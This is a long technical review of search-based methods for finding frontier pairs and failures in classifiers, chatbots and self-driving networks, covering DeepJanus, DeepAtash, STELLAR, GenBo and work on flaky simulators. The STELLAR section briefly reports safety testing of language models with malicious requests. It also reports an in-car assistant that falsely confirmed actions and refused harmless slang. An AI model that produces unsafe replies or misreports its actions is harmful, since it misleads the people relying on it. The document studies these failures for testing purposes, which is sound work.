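Random testing has the lowest average in every column, though under the strict definition its lead over NSGA-II could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In one run with the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random testing found only 89, but NSGA-II's failures were bunched together. NSGA-II found a first failure faster under all three definitions, so it remains the better choice for a tester who needs just one.

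Random testing also covered failures significantly better on MNIST digits, but it hardly needed guidance there because between 18% and 27% of the images on the digit grid failed. The grid had 1,000 images and ten settings per dimension, which implies only three dimensions, far fewer than the number of coordinates in a typical digit's control points.

Pareto selection does better when the goal is to find the best trade-offs. *TESTNAV* (2026) describes a search for combinations of distortions that harm a system's performance most while changing the input least. In one experiment, the Pareto search scored 0.704 and random search 0.510 on a measure of how quickly each method recovers the full set of best trade-offs.

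### What the criticism means for DeepJanus

The theoretical argument hardly applies to DeepJanus, because it outputs an archive of pairs from every generation rather than the last Pareto front. All frontier pairs also have the same $f_2$ of −1, so a severe failure has no advantage over a mild one. DeepJanus samples only the border of the failing region, so an archive that leaves the interior empty isn't defective.

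The experiment is more worrying because novelty and repopulation, the two features that should spread DeepJanus's search, closed on average only about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing. Sorokin and colleagues didn't run DeepJanus itself because it has a different goal, so its archive may cover the frontier better than their modified NSGA-II covered the failures.

CID could be adapted to check this on a small system. The tester would use neighbouring grid points with opposite outcomes as the reference set and measure how far each lies from the nearest pair in the archive. A natural baseline is random testing followed by repeated halving between a pass and a failure. Under the loose definition for the parking system, random testing needs about 28 simulations to find a failure. With ten more for the halving, a budget of 2,000 simulations would yield about 50 tight frontier pairs.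 Under the strict definition, finding a failure takes about 250 simulations, so the same budget would yield about eight pairs, which leaves much more room for a guided search to do better.

The check isn't possible on DeepJanus's own roads, because each road has nine movable control points, or 18 coordinates, and a grid with only ten values per coordinate would need $10^{18}$ simulations.

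## Text: from review classifiers to chatbots

A tester can move a control point on a digit or a road by as little as they like. The smallest change to a text is a single character or word, which readers usually notice and which can reverse the correct answer. Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the seed is a positive review of two sentences: "I went in with low hopes. I was not disappointed." Here are three changed versions:

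| Changed review | Words edited | Characters edited | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I went in with modest hopes. I was not disappointed. | 1 | 5 | Positive |
| I went in with low hopes. I was disappointed. | 1 | 4 | Negative |
| My expectations were poor. The film won me over. | 10 | most | Positive |

Suppose the classifier reads the seed correctly but labels all three versions negative. Its label for the "modest hopes" version is a real fault, and that version forms a tight frontier pair with the seed. The version without "not" really is negative, so the classifier is right, but a tool that assumes the label has stayed the same would report a failure. Counted in characters, this version is even closer to the seed than the "modest hopes" version is. The label for the complete rewrite is also a real fault, but the rewrite shares no words with the seed, so any sensible limit on edits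 would rule them out as a pair.

Comparing embeddings instead of spelling may help with the rewrite, but not necessarily with the missing "not". Huang, He and colleagues (2022) explain in *AEON* that common similarity measures use every word in a text, so changing one word hardly affects the result. They had people check tests from four tools that change words, and 44% were false alarms. One tool changed a "frustrating patchwork" to a "sparkling patchwork" and kept the negative label. Another replaced "charged" with "indicted" in a question about an iPhone battery.

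AEON, their remedy, compares five-word windows around each edit and gives extra weight to the least similar one. It detected changes of meaning with an average precision of 0.69, where 1 is perfect. That was 10% better than the next best measure, but too low for a tester to rely on AEON alone.

### DeepAtash: failures with chosen features

After release, a review classifier may receive many reviews of a kind rare in its training data, such as positive reviews full of negative words. *DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) presents a search that generates failures with the features a developer chooses. The developer picks a target cell in a feature map, for instance reviews with 10 to 15 positive words and 20 to 25 negative ones, as classified by a published word list. The third feature for reviews is the number of verbs, a rough measure of complexity.

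DeepAtash has three fitness functions. One counts the cells between an input and the target. If the target covers the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on feature $i$, its width is $s_i = u_i - l_i$, and an input with value $f_i$ is this far away:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} \lceil (l_i - f_i)/s_i \rceil & \text{if } f_i < l_i \\ 0 & \text{if } l_i \le f_i < u_i \\ \lceil (f_i - u_i)/s_i \rceil & \text{if } f_i > u_i \end{cases}$$

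The brackets mean rounding up, and a value exactly at $u_i$ counts as one cell away. The fitness is the sum over all features. A review with 22 positive and 12 negative words is $\lceil 7/5 \rceil + \lceil 8/5 \rceil = 4$ cells from the example target.

The other two functions are eval, which the search lowers, and sparseness, which it raises. Sparseness works as in DeepJanus, but with single inputs instead of pairs. Because it is debatable how to measure the distance between texts, Zohdinasab and colleagues tried three ways. One counts character edits, another compares vectors from Doc2Vec, a network that summarises a document as a list of numbers, and the third compares heat maps of how much each word contributed to the prediction. With NSGA-II optimising all three functions, runs using Doc2Vec averaged 19.5 failures inside the target cell, compared with 13.7 for character edits and 10.8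 for heat maps. Heat maps also take time to compute, which leaves less of the hour for the search.

DeepAtash's archive has a fixed size, 42 for reviews. Once it is full, DeepAtash compares each new input with the archived one furthest from the target or, if several are equally far, the least sparse of them. The new input replaces the archived one if it is closer to the target, or equally close with a lower eval. At the end, DeepAtash discards every archived input that the classifier handled correctly. Its output doesn't trace a frontier because it contains failures without their passing neighbours and favours severe failures over narrow ones.

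DeepAtash mutates a review in one of three ways:

- It replaces a word with a synonym from WordNet, a dictionary database.
- It adds "and" and a synonym after an adjective, so that "low hopes" could become "low and modest hopes".
- It duplicates a sentence.

To keep the label valid, it rejects any review whose number of positive and negative words differs from the seed's by more than five. A second check, on the proportion of positive to negative words, was switched off in the experiments, so the search could repeat a complaint several times in a favourable review, which might make readers less sure that it is favourable. Zohdinasab and colleagues inspected a sample of the outputs by hand and found that all had kept their labels.

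They compared DeepAtash with DeepHyperion, which tries to fill the whole map, on nine target cells for digits and nine for reviews. Each tool had ten one-hour runs per target. These are the averages for failures inside the target cell:

| | Failures, DeepAtash | DeepHyperion | Clusters of failures reached, DeepAtash | DeepHyperion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16.0 | 1.4 | 55% | 10% |
| IMDB film reviews | 19.5 | 1.7 | 70% | 6% |

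DeepAtash found about 12 times as many targeted failures as DeepHyperion in both domains. The paper's headline figure of up to 29 times matches a single review target, where DeepAtash averaged 32 failures and DeepHyperion averaged 1.1. DeepHyperion did better on one digit target, with 2.4 failures against 1.2.

The choice of targets favoured DeepAtash. A third of them were cells that earlier DeepHyperion runs had left empty, and the rest were cells where DeepHyperion had produced fewer inputs than average. DeepHyperion also had to spread its hour over the entire map. The experiment confirms that targeting a cell works, but the gap between the two tools would probably be smaller for cells chosen for other reasons.

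Zohdinasab and colleagues then trained the classifiers further on the original data plus half of the generated failures, and tested them on the other half. The original classifiers had misclassified every input in that half, so accuracy on it started at 0%. It rose to 97.4–99.5% for reviews and 99.0–99.9% for digits. Accuracy on the original test sets also rose, from 88.2% to as much as 89.6% for reviews and from 99.11% to as much as 99.24% for digits.

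The jump from 0% is less impressive than it looks, because every review seed was positive and every digit seed was a 5. All the held-out review failures therefore had the same correct answer, as did all the digit failures. A classifier could score 100% on the reviews by learning to call every review with the targeted features positive. The original test reviews include negative ones, so the gain on them is evidence against such a crude shortcut. But the retrained classifier was compared only with the original, not with a copy given the same extra training on the original reviews alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from training for longer.

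Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, extends DeepAtash to driving, with a model that stands in for costly simulations.

### Contrast sets: when the answer should change

DeepAtash never deletes a "not", since this could change the correct label, so it can't reveal that a classifier ignores the word. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, tested for such failures by having experts edit existing test examples by hand. The edits are small but usually change the correct answer. In one film review, they changed the viewer's description from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and from "quite sick" to "quite happy". The edited versions of one example form its contrast set.

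The two-sentence review shows how this differs from the frontier pairs that DeepJanus looks for:

| Pair | Correct labels | Classifier's labels | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and "modest hopes" | Positive, positive | Positive, negative | The classifier reacts to an edit that doesn't matter |
| Seed and the version without "not" | Positive, negative | Positive, positive | The classifier misses an edit that does |

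The two inputs in a DeepJanus pair should have the same true label but fall on opposite sides of the classifier's border. The texts in a contrast pair have different true labels, and the classifier passes only if its border also separates them. For this reason, Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets. They also kept classifiers out of the editing process so that the edits wouldn't target one model's quirks.

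They measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets the original and every edited version right. On film reviews, the language model BERT scored 93.8% on the originals, 84.2% on the edited versions and 77.8% on consistency. People scored about 94% on both kinds of review, so the edited ones weren't harder to read. Given its three scores, BERT must have got exactly one review right in nearly all of the remaining 22% of pairs. Those pairs fit the definition of a frontier pair, although nobody searched for them and the correct label differs within each pair.

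Gardner and colleagues defined a contrast set as examples within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, but left experts to judge how to measure that distance and how large it could be. Some of their edited reviews differ from the original in half a dozen places, so a failing pair doesn't show which word the model mishandled.

The edits also take time. Three people spent about 70 hours on 588 film reviews. A good score is only weak evidence, because a model may pass every variation the experts wrote and fail on a relevant one they didn't. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues thought the work was very hard to automate, since a program that pushes a text across the true border must usually be able to do the task itself. Language models can now do many of these tasks, so automation is more realistic, but it is unclear who would check the program.

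### STELLAR: searching over requests

A chatbot has far more possible outputs than a review classifier, which has two. *Decision Potential Surface* (2025) defines a decision boundary for language models and concludes that computing it exactly is infeasible, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the reply. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about $10^{94}$ possible replies of 20 fragments. Testers avoid this problem by sorting replies into passes and failures, which leaves one boundary to find.

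Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *STELLAR*, published a search of this kind in January 2026, with most of the team at BMW. STELLAR came before the diversity-guided tool that borrows from DeepJanus, and it likewise has a language model write each request from a list of features. For an in-car assistant that recommends places to go, there are 13 features of three kinds:

- Content features include the type of venue, the cuisine, the price and the lowest acceptable rating.
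- Style features include politeness, slang and how indirectly the driver asks.
- Perturbation features add deleted words, fillers such as "hm", and words that sound alike, which imitate errors in speech recognition.

STELLAR turns each feature value into a number. For ordered values, it divides the value's position in the list, counting from zero, by the list's length, so a rating of 4 from the options 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 becomes $1/4 = 0.25$. Crossover might swap the cuisines of two requests, and mutation might turn a restaurant into a bakery. Rules remove nonsensical combinations, such as a hospital with a cuisine. The 13 features allow 11,664,000 combinations, and testing them all at five seconds each would take almost two years.

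The assistant's reply gets two scores. One compares the recommended venue with the request. For the other, a language model grades the reply's relevance $R$, directness $D$ and whether it offers a next step $P$:

$$f_1 = 0.55R + 0.30D + 0.15P$$

The weights come from human ratings of whole replies. STELLAR searches for tests that lower both scores, and a test fails if either score is below 0.75. Suppose the three grades on each scale count as 1, 0.5 and 0. A fully relevant reply that is slightly wordy and offers no next step then scores $0.55 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.70$ and fails, even if the venue is perfect. Some reported failures may therefore be clumsy answers rather than wrong ones.

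A separate experiment tested whether language models give unsafe replies to malicious requests. To guide the search, a language model scored each reply from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). Afterwards, the same model was given a different prompt and returned a yes-or-no verdict on each test. The score and the verdict can conflict, which can't happen with eval because its sign is the verdict. A reply with a middling score therefore isn't necessarily close to the border between pass and failure.

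The safety runs lasted two hours and the navigation runs three, with six runs per setting. The baselines were random testing, a method that covers combinations of four features at a time and, for safety only, a coverage-based tool named ASTRAL. The models under test came out between 2023 and 2025, and newer ones exist:

| Task | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate | STELLAR's rate compared with the baselines |
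|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 27% (GPT-5-Chat) | 80% (Mistral 7B) | 2.2 times as high |
| Navigation | 24% (GPT-5-Chat) | 39% (Mistral 7B) | 2.5 times as high |

These are shares of the tests that STELLAR generated while searching for failures, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

### More varied failures

The failures STELLAR finds tend to cluster, because the search stays where it has already succeeded. In the September 2026 follow-up study, Sorokin and colleagues added a reward for distance from earlier failures and adapted the archive and repopulation from DeepJanus. They also added a third task, an assistant that controls windows, lights, heating and other car functions. They ran over a million tests on five systems and eight models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

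To measure variety, they grouped similar failures from all the tools into clusters, drew samples of equal size from each tool and counted the clusters that each sample reached. The table gives averages over the models for four of the systems. "Diverse" is the version that fills free places with the request furthest from the archive:

| System | Failures, STELLAR | Diverse | Random | Clusters reached, STELLAR | Diverse | Random |
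|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

The diverse version finds between a quarter and nearly half fewer failures than STELLAR, but they are spread more widely. Random testing's failures are spread about as widely, as they were in the earlier experiments on parking and digits, but it finds fewer of them. Comparing samples of equal size also understates the spread of STELLAR's full output, since its 207 failures may reach clusters that a small sample misses. On the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype, guided search found significantly more failures for at most one of the three models.

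An engineer at BMW reviewed clusters of failures from that prototype and considered them realistic. The assistant often carried out only part of a request. In other cases it confirmed a change it hadn't made or closed windows nobody had mentioned. It also refused a request that included "kill the fan", probably because it misread the slang as malicious.

The last failure suggests what a frontier pair for a chatbot could look like. If the assistant obeys "turn off the fan" but refuses "kill the fan", the pair isolates the problem much better than the refusal alone. Neither version of STELLAR returns such pairs. Sorokin and colleagues state that their tool, unlike DeepJanus, looks for varied failures rather than boundaries. A tester could search a run's record for two requests that differ in one feature and have opposite outcomes. However, the language model writes a new sentence for every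 description, so the requests may also differ in ways the features don't record.

### Mistaken judges and changing replies

Both studies chose GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged replies that are real failures with the share of all failures it catches, was 0.79 for safety, 0.71 for navigation and 0.96 for car control. The navigation score is based on only 30 replies, each rated by ten people. The raters agreed only moderately about directness, so some of the judge's errors may be differences of opinion.

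A judge's performance also depends on the kind of answer it is asked to give. Sorokin and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 was the best safety judge when it gave a yes-or-no verdict, with an F1 of 0.80, but the worst when it gave a score, with an F1 of 0.40.

An F1 of about 0.8 can mean very different things for a tester. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones:

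| Unsafe replies among 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% |

The better the system, the larger the share of its reported failures that are false alarms. With this judge, a chatbot that never failed would still show a failure rate of 20%, not far below the 27% for GPT-5-Chat. The real judge may raise fewer false alarms, since an F1 score doesn't determine that rate. But the search makes the problem worse, because it keeps the requests whose replies score badly, including replies the judge has misread. A judge's score on a standard set of replies is therefore not enough, and somebody should also check a sample of the failures from the end of a search.

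A chatbot can also reply differently to the same request. Both studies repeated whole runs and averaged the results, which makes the comparison between tools more reliable but doesn't show whether a particular failure would happen again.

As in driving simulators, chance can therefore produce false frontier pairs. Suppose an assistant mishandles each of two similar requests 30% of the time. If the tester sends each request once, the probability that the outcomes differ is $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$, and the requests then look like a frontier pair although the assistant handles them equally well. If the tester sends each request five times and accepts the pair only when one always passes and the other always fails, the probability falls below 0.1%. This requires ten replies per pair, each with its own verdict.

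### Looking for text pairs

The exact border can be found when the inputs are simple enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) uses tables with a few features and turns every possible row into a sentence. Running a language model on all of these sentences shows where its prediction changes and, for any input, which is the nearest input with a different prediction. The study used these results to check the models' own suggestions for the smallest change that would alter their answer. It found the suggestions unreliable, so asking a chatbot for its own frontier pairs is not a substitute for a search.

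For ordinary questions, the method closest to a frontier search is *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which searches for recurring kinds of error. It uses only questions with a checkable answer, and the language model that writes them can search the web and run code to establish that answer. This avoids much of the trouble with judges but leaves out open-ended requests.

ProbeLLM arranges its questions in a tree, where each question branches into the ones made from it. Some branches move to new topics and others change a detail, such as a name. To decide which question $v$ to develop next, it adds the share of earlier attempts that led to failures, $\hat{p}(v)$, to a bonus for questions it has rarely tried:

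$$\hat{p}(v) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(u)}{N(v)}}$$

Here $N(v)$ is the number of attempts from $v$, $N(u)$ is the number from its parent, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. If $\beta$ is 1 and $N(u)$ is 10, a question with four failures in eight attempts scores $0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04$. One with no failures in one attempt scores $0 + 1.52 = 1.52$, so ProbeLLM tries the second question next.

After the search, ProbeLLM groups similar failures. For each failure at the edge of a group, it finds the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. Another language model then describes what the failures have in common, using the correct answers to keep the description from being too broad. If the tested model gets a date calculation wrong across a leap year but right in an ordinary year, the description should mention leap years rather than dates in general.

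Each of these pairs has a passing and a failing member with verified answers, which is more than DeepAtash or STELLAR offers. But ProbeLLM picks the passing member from questions it already has and doesn't try to bring the two closer. Huang and colleagues also say they don't mean "boundary" in the formal sense. A tester could narrow the gap with a chain of one-word edits from one question to the other, but would have to check both the correct answer and the model's reply at every step.

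## Driving: roads, vehicle states and simulators

A network that steers a car influences its own later inputs. If it steers too far left, the next camera image shows the road from further left. A car travelling at 30 km/h and pointing 2.5 degrees away from the direction of its lane drifts sideways by about 0.36 m per second. The car drifts less than 2 cm if the network corrects its course by the next camera image, a twentieth of a second later, but if the network never corrects it, a car that began in the middle of a 4 m lane has its centre over the line after 5.5 seconds. Testers therefore usually simulate the whole drive.

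### Single images and whole drives

Simulations are slow, so it would help if errors on stored images predicted failures on the road. In an image test, each image $x_i$ comes with the angle $y_i$ that a reference driver chose. The network $f$ fails if its average error over the $n$ images exceeds a threshold, such as 2.5 degrees:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |y_i - f(x_i)|$$

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) argues that average error is a poor guide to how well a network drives, because nobody can trace how small errors lead to an eventual failure. A 2020 experiment by Haq and colleagues also suggested this, as two networks often left their lane in a simulator even though their average error on the drive was acceptable.

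Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, repeated that experiment and reached a different conclusion. They thought the original method had diluted the errors by averaging them. A network that is off by 1 degree for 57 seconds and by 10 degrees for the last three has an average error of 1.45 degrees over the minute, so it passes. The "correct" angles were also doubtful, because they came from an autopilot on its own drive. Once the network had drifted, its input images differed from the autopilot's.

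In the new experiment, the researchers averaged only over the three seconds before the car left the road. They took the correct angle for each image from the most similar-looking training image. The networks, Autumn and Chauffeur, drove a small radio-controlled car round an 11 m track and a simulated copy of it. For each network and setting there were 18 drives that failed because fog, blur or another distortion had spoiled the camera images, and 18 normal stretches of driving:

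| Setting | Network | Failing drives with a high image error | Normal stretches with a low image error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 94% |
| Simulator | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 100% |
| Real car | Autumn | 16 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 83% |
| Real car | Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 86% |

When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole drives instead, as in the original study, the image test missed more than half of the 36 simulated failures. (Their table implies 20 misses and their text 26.)

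In one of the nine false alarms on the real car, the Autumn network began to turn left a few images before the human driver had. In another, it steered fully into a right-hand bend that the human had taken more gently. Both count as large errors, but the car stayed on the track.

The replication gives good evidence that image errors are high just before a failure. The evidence for replacing simulation is weaker, because the researchers could identify the last three seconds only after watching the car fail. All the failures also came from spoiled images, which tend to cause large errors. A frontier search has to separate two nearly identical drives, one of which ends off the road, and their image errors may hardly differ until the failure can no longer be avoided.

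### GenBo: moving the car instead of the road

DeepJanus changes the road and always starts the car the same way. GenBo, which Biagiola and Tonella built to find boundary states, keeps the track and weather fixed and changes the car's starting position, speed and orientation. A network that completes a track without trouble may still lose control there if it enters a bend a little too fast.

GenBo describes a starting state as $s = \langle \mathbf{p}, \psi, v \rangle$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is the position on the track, $\psi$ the direction the car points in and $v$ its speed. Acceleration isn't part of the state because the driving system sets it at every step. In the experiments, a state was valid if it met three conditions:

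- The car's centre of mass was inside the 4 m lane.
- Its speed was at most 30 km/h.
- It pointed at most 20 degrees away from the direction of the road.

The network recovers from a state if, starting from it, the network keeps the car in its lane for at least 12.5 seconds. A boundary state pair consists of two valid states within the limits on position, speed and heading given earlier. The network recovers from one of them but not the other. The pair is a frontier pair made of starting states instead of roads.

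The search evolves one pair at a time:

1. It picks a valid state from a recorded drive by an autopilot that keeps to the middle of the lane.
2. It mutates a copy to make a second, slightly harder state, and runs the network from both.
3. If the outcomes differ, it has found a pair already and stores it. If either run failed, it starts again from a new state.
4. If both runs passed, it mutates the pair up to three times in a row without running anything. Each mutation moves the car further from the lane centre, speeds it up or turns it further from the road's direction, and applies the same change to both members so that they stay close.
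5. It runs the last pair in the sequence. If both members fail, it goes back and uses repeated halving to look for a pair with one pass and one failure.
6. If it finds none, it mutates the last pair again, until it has used up its runs for this starting point.

Suppose the first pair starts at 21 and 22 km/h, and the mutations produce pairs at 23 and 24, 25 and 26, and 27 and 28. If the network loses control above 25.5 km/h, both members of the last pair fail. GenBo goes back to 23 and 24, where both pass, and then tries 25 and 26, which is a boundary pair. Halving saves nothing here because the sequence is short. It helps when the last pair still passes, because GenBo can then skip the pairs before it.

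Unlike DeepJanus, GenBo has no novelty reward. Its variety comes from restarting at 40 places along the track.

Biagiola and Tonella tested four versions of the DAVE-2 network, saved at different stages of training, in the Donkey Car simulator. All four could drive two laps from a standing start. They also tested the autopilot, which knows the whole track and should be hard to beat. For comparison they ran a simple evolutionary search that uses the same mutations and keeps whichever pair strays further from the lane centre. Each search had up to 400 simulations, not counting repeats, and the table gives averages over nine runs:

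| Driver | Pairs found by GenBo | Pairs found by the simple search | Radius of GenBo's pairs | Recovery from other drivers' states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 (least trained) | 10.7 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 16% |
| Network 2 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 0.72 | 55% |
| Network 3 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 72% |
| Network 4 (most trained) | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 70% |
| Autopilot | 1.3 | 0 | 0.75 | 99% |

The radius here measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the failing states are from an ideal start, with the car centred, aligned and at rest. It identifies the weakest network but is the same for the autopilot and Network 3. That may be partly because the validity conditions limit how far any state can be from the ideal start.

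The last column is more useful. It shows how often a driver recovers when the researchers put it in the states from the other drivers' pairs. This needs no reference point or distance formula, and two networks face exactly the same situations. But the averages cover slightly different states because each driver skips its own, so Network 3's 72% and Network 4's 70% don't show that Network 3 recovers more reliably. When each is put in the other's failing states, Network 4 recovers from 62% and Network 3 from 54%.

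The autopilot can also be used to check whether a failure was avoidable, a check that DeepJanus lacks. It recovered from 89% of the states in which Network 4 failed, so most of those failures were avoidable. Tuncali and Fainekos (2019) had searched for a related border, between collisions a car could avoid and ones it couldn't.

A failure can be avoidable and still be unlikely. Biagiola and Tonella say their validity conditions ensure that the driving system can reach every valid state, but this seems too strong because the conditions limit position, speed and angle separately. A car at the very edge of the lane, at full speed and pointing 20 degrees outwards, meets all three conditions, yet a network that starts from rest might never get the car into that state.

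### Retraining on the failing states

To turn the pairs into training data, the researchers put the autopilot in each failing state and recorded how it steered for the next five seconds. They left out states the autopilot couldn't handle either. Then they added the images to the original training set and retrained Networks 3 and 4 from scratch.

On eight tracks that neither network had seen in training, retraining raised the average share of successful drives from 8.8% to 32.8% for Network 3 and from 18.8% to 32.5% for Network 4. Network 3's success rate on one track rose from 33% to 81%, but each retrained network still failed at least 99% of its drives on four of the eight tracks. Neither network got worse on the training track.

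It isn't clear how much of this gain depends on the states being at the frontier. The original training data came from three laps by an autopilot that kept to the middle of the lane, so it contained few examples of returning to it. Stocco and colleagues included near-failing drives in their training data because a network needs them to learn to recover. Recordings from random off-centre starts might have helped GenBo's networks too. Retraining on the simple search's pairs brought smaller gains, to 22.8% and 19.5%, but that search found far fewer pairs and so supplied fewer images. A fair test would retrain on the same number of images from ordinary off-centre states.

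### Predicting a drive instead of simulating it

GenBo saves simulations by skipping pairs. Another way is to predict the outcome. Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella (2024), in *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems*, added a surrogate model, a cheap stand-in for the simulator, to their search for failures with chosen features. The new tool is called DeepAtash-LR, and the letters stand for linear regression:

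$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

The inputs $x_1, \dots, x_p$ describe the road. One such formula predicts how close the car comes to leaving its lane. Two others predict features of the driving, namely the car's average position in the lane and how much its steering angle varies.

The search simulates every road at first and records the results. After a set share of its time, it fits the three formulas to those results and uses them to score new roads. It then simulates a road only when the formulas place it in the target cell of the feature map or a neighbouring one. Only simulated results can enter the archive, so a bad prediction can waste time or make the search miss a failure, but it can't add a false failure to the archive.

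A small neural network predicted the lane margin with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the linear formula. Zohdinasab and colleagues still chose the formulas because they were more accurate on the two driving features and took almost no time to fit. An error of 0.31 is tolerable for choosing which roads to simulate, but far too large for finding frontier pairs without simulation, since a road with a predicted margin of 0.2 could easily be a failure.

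The researchers tested the DAVE-2 network in BeamNG on eight target cells, with ten runs of ten hours for each tool and target. The original DeepAtash, which they ran in only three cases, found no failures in or next to the target. DeepAtash-LR found some in all three, although it ran only about 1.4 to 2.5 times as many generations in the same time.

The main comparison was with DeepHyperion-CS, which tries to fill the whole map:

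| Average failures per run | DeepAtash-LR | DeepHyperion-CS |
|---|---|---|
| In the target cell | 3.8 | 0.06 |
| In the target cell or next to it | 5.3 | 0.95 |

The paper's claim of 60 times more targeted failures comes from the first row. (The paper's tables give DeepAtash-LR's average as both 3.62 and 3.82, while the eight individual results average 3.8.) DeepHyperion-CS hit five of the targets once each in ten runs and never hit the other three, so a few more hits would have cut the ratio sharply. When neighbouring cells are also counted, DeepAtash-LR's advantage is between five and six times. The targets were again cells that DeepHyperion-CS had covered thinly or not at all.

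Fine-tuning on 80% of the generated roads raised the success rate on the other 20% from zero to between 57% and 75%, depending on the features. On ten ordinary roads the success rate stayed at 99% or 100% for two feature combinations and fell to 93% for the third. The starting figure of zero is too low if some of the original failures happened by chance, because the old network would then have passed a few of the same roads on a second attempt. The researchers treat the figure as obvious, since every road in the set had made the network fail.

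### Frontiers for agents that learn by trial and error

DAVE-2 doesn't change after training, but the reinforcement-learning agents that AlphaTest evaluates can keep learning when their surroundings change, so AlphaTest needs a different misbehaviour predicate. Suppose an agent has learned to balance a pole on a cart, and the tester makes the pole heavier. The agent may drop the pole at first but learn to balance it after more training. DeepJanus would count the first drop as a failure. AlphaTest lets the agent train further before checking for failure, so each test on this adaptation frontier involves training as well as a run.

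*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler and colleagues, 2022) is closer to GenBo because it looks for states within one environment. As Biagiola and Tonella summarise it, a boundary state there comes just before one in which the agent misbehaves, although the run hasn't ended yet. GenBo's two states are instead alternatives, and neither leads to the other. Tappler and colleagues find boundary states by symbolically exploring the tree of possible runs, which Biagiola and Tonella consider impractical for a driving simulator because its range of states is far larger.

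### When the same test passes and fails

All these searches assume that a simulation gives the same result when repeated. Many simulators let the tester fix the random numbers, but *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) gives three reasons why results can still vary: physics calculations, image rendering, and concurrent processes that don't always finish in the same order. A camera image that reaches the network a moment late can change the steering, and the car's new position then changes every later image.

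Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the effect. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four set-ups and 100 for a fifth, and ran every test ten times with the controllable sources of randomness fixed. The table shows the share of tests that passed at least once and failed at least once:

| Simulator and driver | Staying in lane | Avoiding other cars | Avoiding fixed objects | Reaching the destination | Minutes per run |
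|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% | 1.5 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 5.6 |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 12 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% | 2 |
| BeamNG, built-in autopilot, empty road | 1% | – | – | – | 1 |

Pylot combines several networks with a conventional controller, while Transfuser is one large network that turns camera input into steering. Amini and colleagues suggest that Pylot's controller smooths out small differences between images. They also conclude that BeamNG is flakier than CARLA, but each simulator ran a different autopilot, which could explain part of the difference in flakiness.

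The last row, with one car and no traffic, comes closest to DeepJanus's roads, but it is only partly reassuring. The driver was BeamNG's autopilot, and a single network such as DAVE-2 may be more sensitive, as Transfuser was. The 1% is also an average over random roads. Noise does the most harm near the border, and most of those roads are probably far from it.

Noise also depends on the simulator. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA and none in MetaDrive, another open-source simulator.

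Some testers discard flaky tests, as *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* did when building its dataset. Doing so would remove many of the inputs that a frontier search is meant to find. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one in which the simulation had broken the laws of physics (the streets disappeared). In the others, either the driving system had become unstable or ordinary small variations had led to different results. Both can point to real weaknesses.

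GenBo instead runs both states three more times when it finds a pair, and stores the pair if the outcomes differ in at least two of these repeats. After the search, it runs both states another ten times and drops the pair only if the outcomes never differ.

This check is more reliable than a single run, but it can still accept pairs with no border between them. Suppose the network fails 30% of the time from each of two states, like the assistant in the chatbot example. There is no border between the states, but a single run from each gives different outcomes 42% of the time. The outcomes differ in at least two of three repeats with probability 38%, so GenBo stores the pair in $0.42 \times 0.38 \approx 16\%$ of cases. The final ten repeats would almost never remove it.

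Those ten repeats could support a stricter rule at no extra cost. For instance, the tester could accept a pair only if one state fails at most twice in ten runs and the other at least eight times. With invented chances of failure, the two rules compare as follows:

| Chance of failure, first state | Second state | GenBo stores the pair | Pair meets the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 16% | 0.1% |
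| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.6% |
| 40% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
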